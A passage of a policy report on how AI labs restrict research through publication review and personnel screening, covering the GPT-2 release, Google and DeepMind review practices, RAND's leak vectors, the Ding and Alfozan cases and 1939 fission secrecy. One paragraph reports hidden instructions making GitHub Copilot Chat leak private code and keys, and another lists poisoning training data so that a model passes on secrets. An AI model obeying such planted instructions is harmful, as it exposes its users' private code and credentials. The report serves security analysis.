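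The lab can publish the whole paper, withhold it, or choose something in between. It could announce the result but leave out the settings. It could also delay the paper, and the Partnership distinguishes between delays that end on a date announced in advance, when safeguards are complete, or when an outside event occurs, such as another group coming close to publishing the same thing. The lab could also release the work in stages and watch how people use each part.

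Leaving out details is riskier than it looks. In one of the Partnership's scenarios, a company misjudges which parts of a project are safe to publish, and a student reconstructs the rest.

The lab could also show the full paper only to selected readers. In computer security, someone who finds a flaw in a program customarily tells its maker before telling the public. The Partnership doubts that this custom transfers easily to AI, because often nobody can fix the problem. A new technique for making convincing fake video, for example, exploits a weakness in human eyesight. The lab could share the work with people who build detection tools, but anyone can claim to be one of them, so it would have to vet its readers as well as its staff.

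### Review to prevent misuse

OpenAI made the best-known attempt to limit a release because of possible misuse. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, and released only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

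By then, two researchers from Brown University had built and released their own copy of GPT-2. This was possible partly because OpenAI had described the model's design in a paper at the outset. The staged release delayed access to the weights but left most of the insight public, the reverse of what publication review for insights is meant to do.

OpenAI has released less over time. It offered GPT-3 in 2020 through an online service and kept the weights. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. In its 2018 charter, the company had predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing, but it did not mention competition as a reason. Anthropic said in a 2023 statement of its views on safety that it generally does not publish research that makes models more capable, because it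 does not want to speed up progress. This policy also keeps Anthropic's methods from its competitors.

The Partnership on AI tried to establish common practices for publication decisions that had been made case by case, as with GPT-2. In a 2021 white paper, it made six recommendations to individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. It asked researchers to discuss the likely consequences of their work openly, research leaders to consider those consequences early in a project, and conferences to assess risk separately from scientific merit. The Partnership thought that publishing as openly as possible would usually be the responsible choice, and that review should identify the exceptions.

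Conferences adopted some of these recommendations. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, had already begun requiring authors to discuss the wider effects of their work in 2020, and it replaced the required statement with a checklist in 2021. Authors complete the checklist after finishing the research, later than the Partnership wanted. The recommendations did not bind companies, which developed their own reviews differently. The Partnership had foreseen one such development in a scenario about a company that presents its publication policy as a matter of responsibility but uses it to protect its intellectual property.

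### Review to protect a reputation

In June 2020, according to employees, Google added a review for "sensitive topics" to its existing trade-secret check. Reuters reported the change that December in an article carried by Insurance Journal, *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020). Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on subjects such as face analysis or the categorisation of people by race, gender or political affiliation. The sensitive topics also included the oil industry, China, Israel, COVID-19, home security, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services.

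Few of these subjects relate closely to trade secrets or weapons. According to an internal page, projects that seemed inoffensive increasingly raised "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". Some of these are good reasons for a second opinion. For example, a study that sorts people by race can harm them, and a lawyer may spot a privacy problem that an engineer would miss.

In at least three cases, Google asked authors to avoid casting its technology in a negative light. One paper was about systems that recommend videos and articles. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but said they need not hide the real challenges. In the draft, they warned that such systems can promote disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarisation. In the published version, they wrote that the systems can promote accurate information, fairness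 and diversity of content, and they removed every reference to Google's products.

Another paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a *Harry Potter* novel. Its authors and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails. Google allowed the technical finding to be published, but the authors removed a passage on how such disclosures could infringe copyright or break European privacy law. A reviewer worried about misuse would have focused on the extraction method, but the removed passage concerned the company's legal exposure.

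Four staff researchers told Reuters they believed Google was starting to interfere with crucial studies of technology's harms. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, who led an AI ethics team with Timnit Gebru, said that blocking papers for reasons unrelated to scientific quality would amount to censorship. Gebru left Google that month. She says Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish a paper on the harms of language models, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Reuters could not determine whether her paper went through the sensitive-topics review, so her case is weaker evidence about that procedure than the edited drafts are. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the company was working to improve its reviews because too many checks could become cumbersome.

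### Review to protect a product: Google DeepMind

By 2025, Google's restrictions also covered the methods themselves. On 1 April the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had made it much harder to publish. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarises the new rules as a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. The embargo applied to work the company considered strategic, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, and the controls were tightest for generative AI, the technology behind Gemini.

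Google's experience with the transformer helps to explain the change. OpenAI built its GPT models on the transformer while Google was slow to turn it into products. One current Google researcher told the Financial Times that they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today. How much a six-month embargo would have helped Google depends on how soon others would have found the idea themselves.

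DeepMind also barred some papers outright, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, including papers with sensitive information about Gemini and comparisons that made Gemini look bad. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that researchers described the company holding back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, reportedly because publishing it might look hostile. A competitor could learn something from a paper about Gemini's training, but an unfavourable test result mostly embarrasses Google. In the imaginary data-filtering paper, a reviewer applying these rules might cut the settings to keep them from competitors and the comparison with the rival's model to avoid embarrassment.

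Staff complained most about their careers. Researchers establish their standing by publishing, and one told the Financial Times that a ban on publishing is "a career killer". Some left directly because of this. Even a temporary embargo can deprive an author of credit if another group publishes first, and the Partnership on AI had noted that researchers have no way to register a discovery without publishing it in full. It had also predicted that talented young researchers might choose employers with no review. A lab that relies on publication review to protect its secrets may therefore lose researchers who know those secrets.

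DeepMind replied that it still shared a great deal of research, but it acknowledged that its policy had changed. ITdaily traces the change to 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain. Unhappy employees may be more willing than satisfied ones to talk to a newspaper, but DeepMind's acknowledgment means the evidence for the change doesn't depend on them alone. None of the accounts includes the number of papers the embargo affected.

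Critics outside DeepMind may have overstated the consequences of its new rules. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, doubted that DeepMind would release a project like AlphaFold as readily under them, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). But the reported rules mainly restrict work that competes with Gemini, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, does not compete with it.

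There is no sign that DeepMind has relaxed them since. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* that in January 2026 Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said commercial pressure meant companies could no longer share some work as openly. He called this "a shame" but understandable. That August, Google moved control of its AI work from London to Silicon Valley. Insider.gr's *Google*, relaying the Financial Times, describes the aim as a shift from a culture of scientific research to a business built on AI products. Hassabis became DeepMind's chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of developing Gemini.

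In the same month, Google announced that the 90 people who assess its models for risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones, would move from DeepMind to Global Affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The team's head, Helen King, said its work would not change and the company would still support outside publication, according to the Russian-language report *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026). Several members of the team worried about their independence. The move puts people who study the harms of Google's models under managers whose job includes defending the company to governments, though it does not show that Global Affairs now approves their papers.

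### Meta's research laboratory

Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR) had given its scientists unusual freedom to share their work since Yann LeCun co-founded it in 2013. In autumn 2025, The Information reported that FAIR would have to submit its research to an extra review before publication. Two people described the change, and six said that some members of the lab saw it as a new restriction on their freedom. Meta had been pressing FAIR to contribute more to the company's products and spend less time on publications that could help competitors.

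According to heise online's *FAIR*, a Meta spokesperson replied that research remained one of the pillars of the company's AI division and that Meta had not prevented researchers from publishing. Both accounts can be true, because an extra review can slow a paper down or discourage someone from writing it even if no paper is refused.

LeCun told colleagues in September that perhaps he should resign as FAIR's chief scientist. In November he announced that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company, with Meta as a planned partner, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). He and his colleagues had several reasons besides the new review rule to think Meta no longer valued their kind of research. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* mentions another grievance, the appointment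 of Shengjia Zhao as chief scientist of Meta's new superintelligence group, and LeCun had long argued that language models were the wrong approach. Fortune (2025) adds that Meta cut about 600 AI jobs in October, and that former employees had already described FAIR as dying slowly.

### How an outsider could tell the motives apart

A company can use the same form, committee and set of outcomes to guard its secrets, prevent misuse and protect its image. Its stated reason does little to show which purpose is behind a decision, since "sensitive" covers all three, but the decisions themselves should differ depending on the purpose.

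| | Commercial secrecy | Prevention of misuse | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reviewers cut | Methods, settings, failed attempts | Details that would help an attacker | Criticism of the company and its products |
| Who sees the work early | Nobody outside | People who can fix or defend against the problem | Nobody outside |
| What ends the delay | A product launch, or rivals catching up | Safeguards are ready | Authors soften the wording |

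DeepMind's embargo fits the commercial column best. Six months is long enough to release a product, but safeguards against a dangerous method won't necessarily be ready by then. The reported block on papers about OpenAI's weaknesses seems to be more about reputation, because a lab concerned about misuse would normally warn OpenAI, wait for a fix and then publish.

For comparison, Sherwood News reports that Anthropic restricted the full version of its Mythos model to trusted partners in 2026, after the model found thousands of flaws in widely used software. That decision concerned a model, not a paper. Early access for selected partners is what one would expect from a company trying to limit misuse, though Anthropic could also have had a commercial motive.

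Outsiders need to see the drafts to apply these tests, but they normally see only what a company publishes. Google's edits became public because people showed Reuters internal correspondence and earlier versions. The number of published papers is a poor substitute. Dean said in 2020 that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in a year, but that figure doesn't show which papers reviewers had softened or stopped.

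Former employees could fill some of the gap if their contracts let them. In October 2026, researchers at DeepMind in Britain protested against a contract clause that barred them from criticising Google for life. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that Google told staff it would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and that it removed the lifelong restriction for new hires but did not change existing contracts. British law already overrides such clauses for certain public-interest disclosures, but a researcher who thinks a reviewer weakened a paper to make a product look better may not be sure of qualifying.

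Labs could make the question easier to answer by publishing their criteria and, once a year, the number of papers they delayed or withheld for each reason. Competitors would learn almost nothing from the totals. An outside panel of the kind the Partnership on AI proposed could check a sample of the decisions, since a company might otherwise give security as the reason for holding back a result that was only embarrassing.

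### When a conference screens the authors

Conferences can also restrict what researchers publish, and in March 2026 NeurIPS briefly restricted submissions by affiliation. US sanctions law already barred it from accepting papers from Specially Designated Nationals, the people and organisations on a US Treasury blocking list, because peer review and publishing count as services to them. According to The Transmitter, the conference's 2026 handbook, released on 23 March, linked to a search tool that covers a wider range of sanctions. This apparently excluded companies such as Huawei and the chip maker SMIC, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*.

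Chinese scientific bodies responded within days. The China Computer Federation called on researchers to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting papers to it, and threatened to remove the conference from its recommended list. *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*, an article in the Chinese state-media outlet Global Times, reports that the China Association for Science and Technology stopped funding attendance and said it would not count NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative work in its evaluations.

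On 27 March NeurIPS apologised. It blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and said it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations. The corrected rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, still excludes Specially Designated Nationals and anyone the conference reasonably believes to represent or be affiliated with them. The apology followed the boycott so closely that outsiders can't tell how long the mistake would have lasted without the boycott.

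The wider ban would have kept some Chinese companies from presenting their methods to an international audience that includes their American competitors. It would not have kept American insights from China, because anyone there could still have read the conference's papers. The Wire China (2026) reported in April that the fallout had outlasted the rule, with some Chinese scientists rejecting invitations to help oversee the conference's reviews.

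## Which leaks does screening stop?

Personnel screening and publication review cover people whom a company trusts, or is about to trust, with an insight. An outsider may get the same insight by hacking into the company, bugging a meeting room or studying its products. There is no public count of how AI research insights have leaked, so nobody can say what share of leaks screening prevents. The evidence is mainly expert opinion about what attackers could do, plus a few criminal cases.

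### What attackers could do

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, which are individual techniques for obtaining an insight without permission. A real operation usually combines several. For example, a spy might bribe a cleaner to plant a device, then use it to steal a password.

The RAND team took 38 of the vectors from the earlier study of model weights and added six that matter more for insights:

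- former employees who share what they know
- elicitation, in which someone draws out a secret through apparently innocent conversation
- surveillance from outside the building
- recorders and cameras hidden inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoned training data that makes a company's own model pass on secrets

Most of these methods would be useless for stealing weights, because the files are too large, but an insight may be short enough to fit on a whiteboard. In a 2016 experiment that the RAND team cites, testers tried to read sensitive information off screens and desks at 46 companies in eight countries. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

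Twenty experts judged how feasible the vectors were. They received worksheets two weeks before the two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, which ten of them attended while the other ten contributed remotely. The RAND team also interviewed eight experts individually. For each vector, the experts gave yes-or-no answers for the five strengths of attacker to which RAND matches its security levels, and the team combined these answers into a score from 1 to 5. The team then compared the scores with the experts' ratings of the defences, and adjusted its security levels where the defences looked too weak or too strong.

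A high score therefore means that most of the experts thought an attack was possible, but even an attack that all twenty considered feasible could be rare.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that experts thought even an amateur could exploit weaknesses such as exposed passwords, badly configured systems, compromised open-source software and former employees. These attacks succeed mainly because the company makes a mistake. But the experts worried most about human intelligence, which means getting secrets through people. They overwhelmingly agreed that insiders and human-intelligence operations are among the main risks to insights.

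The participants' backgrounds probably affected some of their answers. Those from intelligence mostly considered soundproofed rooms and shielded buildings essential against state attackers, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that these measures were worth the cost. The agreement about insiders is more persuasive because it included both groups.

### What each check covers

| Route | Personnel screening | Publication review | Other defences |
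|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery or blackmail | Partly | No | Compartments, monitoring |
| Planted candidates | Partly | No | Compartments |
| Papers and prepared talks | No | Yes | Training |
| Careless conversation | Very little | Very little | Training, compartments |
| Staff who join rivals | Very little | No | Nondisclosure agreements, exit procedures |
| Hacking | No | No | Cybersecurity |
| Inference from a model's outputs | No | No | Limits on what the product reveals |
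| AI assistants with wide access to code | No | No | Restrictions on the assistant |

Personnel screening is best suited to preventing bribery and blackmail, since it looks for debts, grievances and relationships that an adversary could exploit. But the two best-known spies among RAND's examples held US government clearances, which involve deeper checks than a company can make. Robert Hanssen of the FBI sold secrets to Moscow, and Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency helped Cuba because of her political views, each for more than fifteen years.

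A planted candidate is even harder to detect, because an intelligence service will choose someone with a clean record and can train them for years before they apply. Screening may force the service to spend more time and money on each candidate, which would deter a weaker attacker more than a leading state.

Publication review deals with a leak that is largely missing from the catalogue of 44 vectors, because nobody has to attack a company to read the papers it publishes. A reviewer can remove a training setting from a speaker's slides but can't control what the speaker says if asked about it over dinner. Such elicitation works on loyal employees, so a background check is unlikely to identify those at risk. Researchers often don't know which details their employer considers secret, and a review could at least tell them.

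Staff who join rivals may leak secrets without any persuasion from a spy. California generally does not enforce contracts that stop employees from working for a competitor. A nondisclosure agreement still applies, but a researcher cannot forget which experiments failed, and may not realise that this knowledge belongs to a former employer. Personnel screening can do little to prevent such leaks, because wanting a better job is not a sign of disloyalty.

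Hackers can bypass both checks. A hacker who takes over a screened employee's account can open everything the employee can. The earlier RAND study reported that 57% of employees write passwords on sticky notes, and that about 5.5 in every 1,000 code submissions on GitHub contain an unprotected password or key. A stronger attacker can buy a zero-day, a software flaw the maker doesn't yet know about, for $10,000 to $2.5 million.

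Someone can study a model from outside without an account on the lab's internal systems. Researchers have recovered the embedding matrix, one internal component, of some OpenAI models by sending queries through the company's ordinary paid service. Experts in the earlier RAND study disagreed widely about how much more an attacker could extract this way.

AI coding assistants can also leak code to outsiders. In 2025, a researcher showed that hidden instructions could make GitHub's Copilot Chat reveal source code and access keys from private projects. RAND's security level 4 bans assistants that send code to outside vendors. A company's own assistant could still reveal one compartment's methods to staff in another, even if the company had vetted all its staff thoroughly.

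Seven of the 44 vectors fall under human intelligence, and personnel screening mainly addresses four of them: bribery, extortion, seduction and planted candidates. Vetting employees does nothing about another of the seven, pressure on the company itself, such as from an investor who demands access. Screening also helps with some of the physical vectors when an insider would carry them out. A single vector could account for most leaks, so the share of vectors that screening addresses doesn't show what share of leaks it would stop.

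### Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding was an insider who copied files, the kind of leak that personnel screening should be best at preventing. He moved from China to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He had access to confidential information about the supercomputers Google uses to train and run AI models. Some of this was about chips and other hardware, which RAND does not count as insights, but it also included software that makes thousands of chips work together.

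Ding began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. He avoided detection at first by copying material into Apple's Notes app and converting the notes to PDFs before uploading them, according to SFist's *Bay Area Man Arrested For Stealing AI Trade Secrets From Google* (2024). Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he took more than 500 files, while NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that prosecutors later alleged more than 1,000 and presented over 2,000 pages at trial.

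During the same period, a Chinese technology company called Rongshu offered to make Ding its chief technology officer. He visited the company in late 2022 and founded another, Zhisuan, in 2023. Zhisuan said in a document that it could "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Prosecutors said Ding told Google about neither company and had an intern use his Google badge so that he would appear to be at work while he was promoting Zhisuan in China. Google discovered the copying in December 2023, about 19 months after it began. A Google investigator interviewed Ding, who promptly resigned.

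In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stand, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network.

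Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Judge Chhabria described the theft in his August ruling as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". At sentencing, he called it systematic and brazen. The August description is more worrying for Google, because it means a feeble effort went unnoticed for more than a year and a half.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan

The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, involves a hidden recorder, one of the six vectors that RAND added for insights. The FBI arrested him on 9 October 2026. He faces one charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. No court has ruled on his guilt.

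Prosecutors allege that from mid-August Alfozan asked an AI productivity tool where OpenAI staff met outside partners and which meetings were scheduled in a particular room. According to Kikar's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, a Hebrew-language account of the complaint, they also cite questions sent to a chatbot through his partner's account about building a recorder and operating it remotely. OpenAI staff found a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September and set up a camera. Prosecutors say the camera filmed him looking behind the television on 5 October, and that security staff found a similar recorder that day in a bag containing his wallet and identity card.

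The government said it had found several electronic devices at Alfozan's home, and his lawyers replied that the family used them to monitor heat, water use and the cat's litter box, as Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*. The judge refused bail on 19 October because of Alfozan's connections to Saudi Arabia, where he is a citizen.

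On 24 November, the same judge agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays CNBC. Prosecutors opposed his release and objected that the defence was treating their investigation as finished. If Alfozan did plant the recorder, it is still unclear why or for whom.

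OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. But a recorder was discovered, and a recorder could capture a discussion of a training method without anyone opening a file, so OpenAI's statement is less reassuring than it would be after a hacking attack.

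### What screening could have seen

Both men were lawful permanent residents during the conduct at issue, so neither was a foreign person under US export rules. Ding probably was one when Google hired him, but he became a permanent resident in 2021, the year before he began copying files. Alfozan had been a permanent resident since 2020 and joined OpenAI in July 2025. A company that screened only foreign persons would have stopped checking Ding before he began copying files and would never have checked Alfozan.

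| Check | Ding | Alfozan (on the allegations) |
|---|---|---|
| Export status | A foreign person when hired, but not when he copied the files | Not a foreign person when hired |
| Government lists | Sanctions on his business network came only after his conviction | No reported match |
| Foreign contacts | Work for Chinese firms, if Google had asked again after 2022 | A role at a Riyadh investment firm, frequent travel, contact with a Saudi royal |
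| Continuing monitoring | Uploads, and badge use while he was abroad | Questions to an internal tool about rooms and meetings |

Whether screening would have caught Ding depends mostly on when it was done. A foreign-contacts review in 2019 would apparently have found nothing. By early 2023, he was dealing with Chinese investors and had a second job, but he hid this from Google and would presumably have lied on a questionnaire. A search of Chinese business records might have turned up his company, as might the comparison of badge records with travel that RAND recommends at level 4. Software that detected the uploads could have caught him without any information about China.

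A lab might also have given Ding only the basic checks. Khawam and Schnabel's tiers depend largely on access to unreleased models and weights, but Ding worked on computing infrastructure, whose secrets the tiers might not cover unless the lab adapted them.

Alfozan's connections were easier to see. Hindustan Times' *Who is Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI employee caught planting a recording device* reports that he became a partner at Raed Ventures, a Riyadh investment firm, in 2023, and the firm described him on its website. His lawyers say he travelled to and from Saudi Arabia 20 times in five years. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), citing WIRED, reports that prosecutors allege a member of the Saudi royal family was in frequent contact with him throughout 2025 and 2026 and tried to recruit him for an AI project in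 Saudi Arabia. A questionnaire would have revealed that contact only if he had mentioned it.

A lab that copied the wording of the US arms-export rules could have missed even Alfozan's visible connections, because the list of restricted countries has not traditionally included Saudi Arabia. A broader questionnaire would have revealed his investment role and his travel, but neither is evidence of spying. Many immigrant engineers visit family in their home countries, and advise and receive job offers from companies there. A careful lab could have learned all of this about him and still reasonably hired him.

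Ranking jobs by access would not have helped either. According to the complaint, Alfozan had no permission to attend the meetings in that room, so the company would not have considered the secrets discussed there when ranking his job. A hidden recorder gives an employee access that the company never granted. Regular searches of meeting rooms would work against anyone who planted one, whatever their background.

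Publication review was irrelevant to both cases. Both also involve people who were caught, or who are accused after someone found a device. A more careful thief might go undetected, leaving no case to study.

### How many innocent people a check flags

Many innocent employees have backgrounds like Alfozan's, which creates a statistical problem for screening. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, five of whom are leaking information or will leak it, and uses a check that flags 80% of leakers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. These numbers are illustrative. No company has enough known leakers to measure such rates, and 80% is probably generous.

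| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakers | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Other staff | about 250 | about 4,745 | 4,995 |

The check flags four of the five leakers and about 250 innocent people, so only about 1.6% of the people it flags are leakers. The share is this low because innocent staff outnumber leakers by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false flags than there are leakers.

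The US National Research Council made a similar calculation in its 2003 report *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*. It imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a polygraph more accurate than the evidence supported. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 innocent employees would fail too. If they made the test harder to fail, so that only about 40 innocent employees failed, it would miss eight of the spies. The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening employees.

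The council's example has the same proportion of spies and the same detection rate as the AI company above, but three times the rate of false alarms. At that rate, the company would wrongly flag about 800 of its 5,000 staff.

A second check can reduce the number of innocent people on the list. Suppose the company investigates all 254 people with a different method that has the same error rates. It would keep about three of the four leakers on its list and only 12 or 13 innocent people. But this calculation assumes that the two methods make unrelated mistakes. A researcher with relatives and business partners abroad might worry both a questionnaire reviewer and an interviewer for the same innocent reasons, in which case the second check would clear fewer people than calculated.

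The company could also screen only the 200 employees with the most sensitive access, in which case it would wrongly flag about ten of them. This would spare most of the staff, but it would make a flagged person more likely to be a leaker only if leakers are more common among those 200 than in the rest of the company. That is plausible, because spies try to recruit people who know valuable information. But it would not have helped with someone like Ding if the company had left him out of the group.

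The harm from a false alarm depends on what the company does next. If it has a short conversation with each person flagged, 250 false alarms are a nuisance. If it fires them or takes away their access, it would be treating about 62 innocent employees as suspects for each leaker it found, and some of them would probably take their knowledge to a rival.

### How much time secrecy buys

Even an insight that never leaks won't stay exclusive forever, because rivals may find it themselves. In a simple model of how much time a publication delay can gain, rivals rediscover the idea at a constant rate, so a month without a discovery doesn't change the chance of one in the next month. *T* is the average time they would take, and *D* is the length of the embargo. Without an embargo, rivals learn the idea at once from the paper. With one, they learn it when they rediscover it or when the embargo ends,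 whichever happens first.

The chance that they still lack the idea after *t* months is e<sup>−*t*/*T*</sup>. Adding up this chance over the length of the embargo gives the average delay:

average delay = *T*(1 − e<sup>−*D*/*T*</sup>)

A six-month embargo like Google DeepMind's delays rivals by an average of 4.7 months if they would otherwise take a year, on average, to find the idea, but by only 2.6 months if they would take three months.

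| Average time to rediscovery | Six-month embargo | Twelve-month embargo | Never published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.6 months | 2.9 months | 3 months |
| 12 months | 4.7 months | 7.6 months | 12 months |
| 36 months | 5.5 months | 10.2 months | 36 months |

If rivals are close to finding an idea themselves, a longer embargo delays them by almost nothing. When they would take an average of three months (*T*), doubling the embargo from six months to twelve adds about ten days to the delay, while the researchers wait another six months for credit.

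Leaks shorten the delay further. Suppose an insight also leaks at a constant rate, after an average of *L* months, and that leaks and rediscoveries are independent. The two rates add, so *T* in the formula becomes *TL*/(*T* + *L*). If rediscovery and leakage would each take a year on average, a six-month embargo delays rivals by 3.8 months instead of 4.7.

The same formula gives a rough value for personnel screening. If screening halved the leak rate in that example, it would add 0.4 months, or about 13 days, to the benefit of the embargo. If the company never published the idea, the same screening would extend the average delay from six months to eight. Screening is therefore worth more when a lab plans to keep a method secret for years than when it only wants to launch a product before the paper appears. It is worth less if most leaks come from hacking or departing staff, because it would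 reduce the overall leak rate by much less than half.

*T* also depends on which rival the company is worried about. If six rivals are working independently and each would take 18 months on average, the first will succeed after an average of three months. A company that wants to stay ahead of all of them should use three months, while a government worried about one particular state would use the time that state's researchers need.

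These results depend on the guess for *T*, and labs have little basis for making one. They can see when a competitor publishes an idea, but not when the competitor first had it. The model also assumes that rivals can use the idea as soon as they learn it, but those without enough chips or engineers can't. The rate of discovery is also unlikely to be constant. It will tend to rise as other researchers publish related work, and it may jump when the company releases a product that shows the method is possible.

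## What did earlier voluntary schemes achieve?

An embargo keeps an idea from rivals only until somebody else publishes it. Physicists' first attempt to keep nuclear fission research out of the journals ended in 1939, when one French team refused to take part. A second attempt succeeded the following year. Researchers and companies have since tried voluntary restraint in cryptography, influenza research and DNA manufacture. Restraint seems to work better when few people can produce the dangerous knowledge, they agree that it is dangerous, they trust whoever reviews it, and nobody profits from ignoring the agreement.

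### Uranium, 1939 and 1940

In January 1939, physicists in America learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split other nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might power a reactor or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about such a reaction for more than five years. In 1935 he had urged physicists to share dangerous results only with colleagues in a few countries. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Britain's leading physicists thought the reaction unworkable and found the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

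On 2 February 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the main French group. In reminiscences printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard says he proposed that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if fission released neutrons. His letter said a cable might follow. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had answered Szilard's proposal with "Nuts!", and two days after Szilard's letter he wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission work without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, so the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

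The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. Szilard and another Hungarian, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi to withhold the result. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to follow the majority and asked the *Physical Review*, which handled most of the important American physics papers, to hold the group's papers. On 31 March, Victor Weisskopf cabled a complete plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery. The journals would delay printing, and cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts.

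Most of the people they approached agreed. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold future papers. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr joined although he doubted that anyone could keep the secret. But in early April, Joliot-Curie replied that he would publish.

According to Weart, Joliot-Curie had little sympathy with secrecy in principle. His team could also hardly believe that every laboratory would keep an unprecedented promise that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If the French stayed silent while others published, they might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They expected Germany and the Soviet Union to get hold of the manuscripts anyway. An American news report had also wrongly claimed that the Carnegie group had already made the French discovery,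 so it no longer seemed to be a secret. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, mentions only a letter in the *Physical Review*, sent before all the Americans had joined. Weart's longer list of reasons is more credible because he used the French team's papers and recollections.

Later in April, the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, alerted their governments. The Columbia group had already given up on secrecy and released its papers.

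Szilard then asked a new US government committee on uranium to deal with secrecy. He suggested extra pay for young physicists who withheld papers, because they had not yet established their reputations. The committee did nothing, and in April 1940 an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

Some physicists were already keeping results secret. Szilard withheld his calculations for a reactor. Fermi and a colleague had found by measurement that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which mattered because a reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. Fermi thought it absurd to hide the figure, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, asked him to keep it secret. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton delayed a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that could also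 undergo fission. Turner didn't realise that he had described the easiest route to a bomb.

In June, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the process Turner had predicted, because they had not seen its connection to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was organising a stronger scheme through the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences. Smyth dates Breit's proposal to April 1940, and Weart dates it to about the beginning of June. Breit asked journal editors to send his committee every paper related to fission before publication. The committee sent the papers to physicists for comment, released the harmless ones and circulated the others to a limited number of researchers. Breit told authors that he expected to publish their work eventually, with its original date and an acknowledgement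 of their public spirit.

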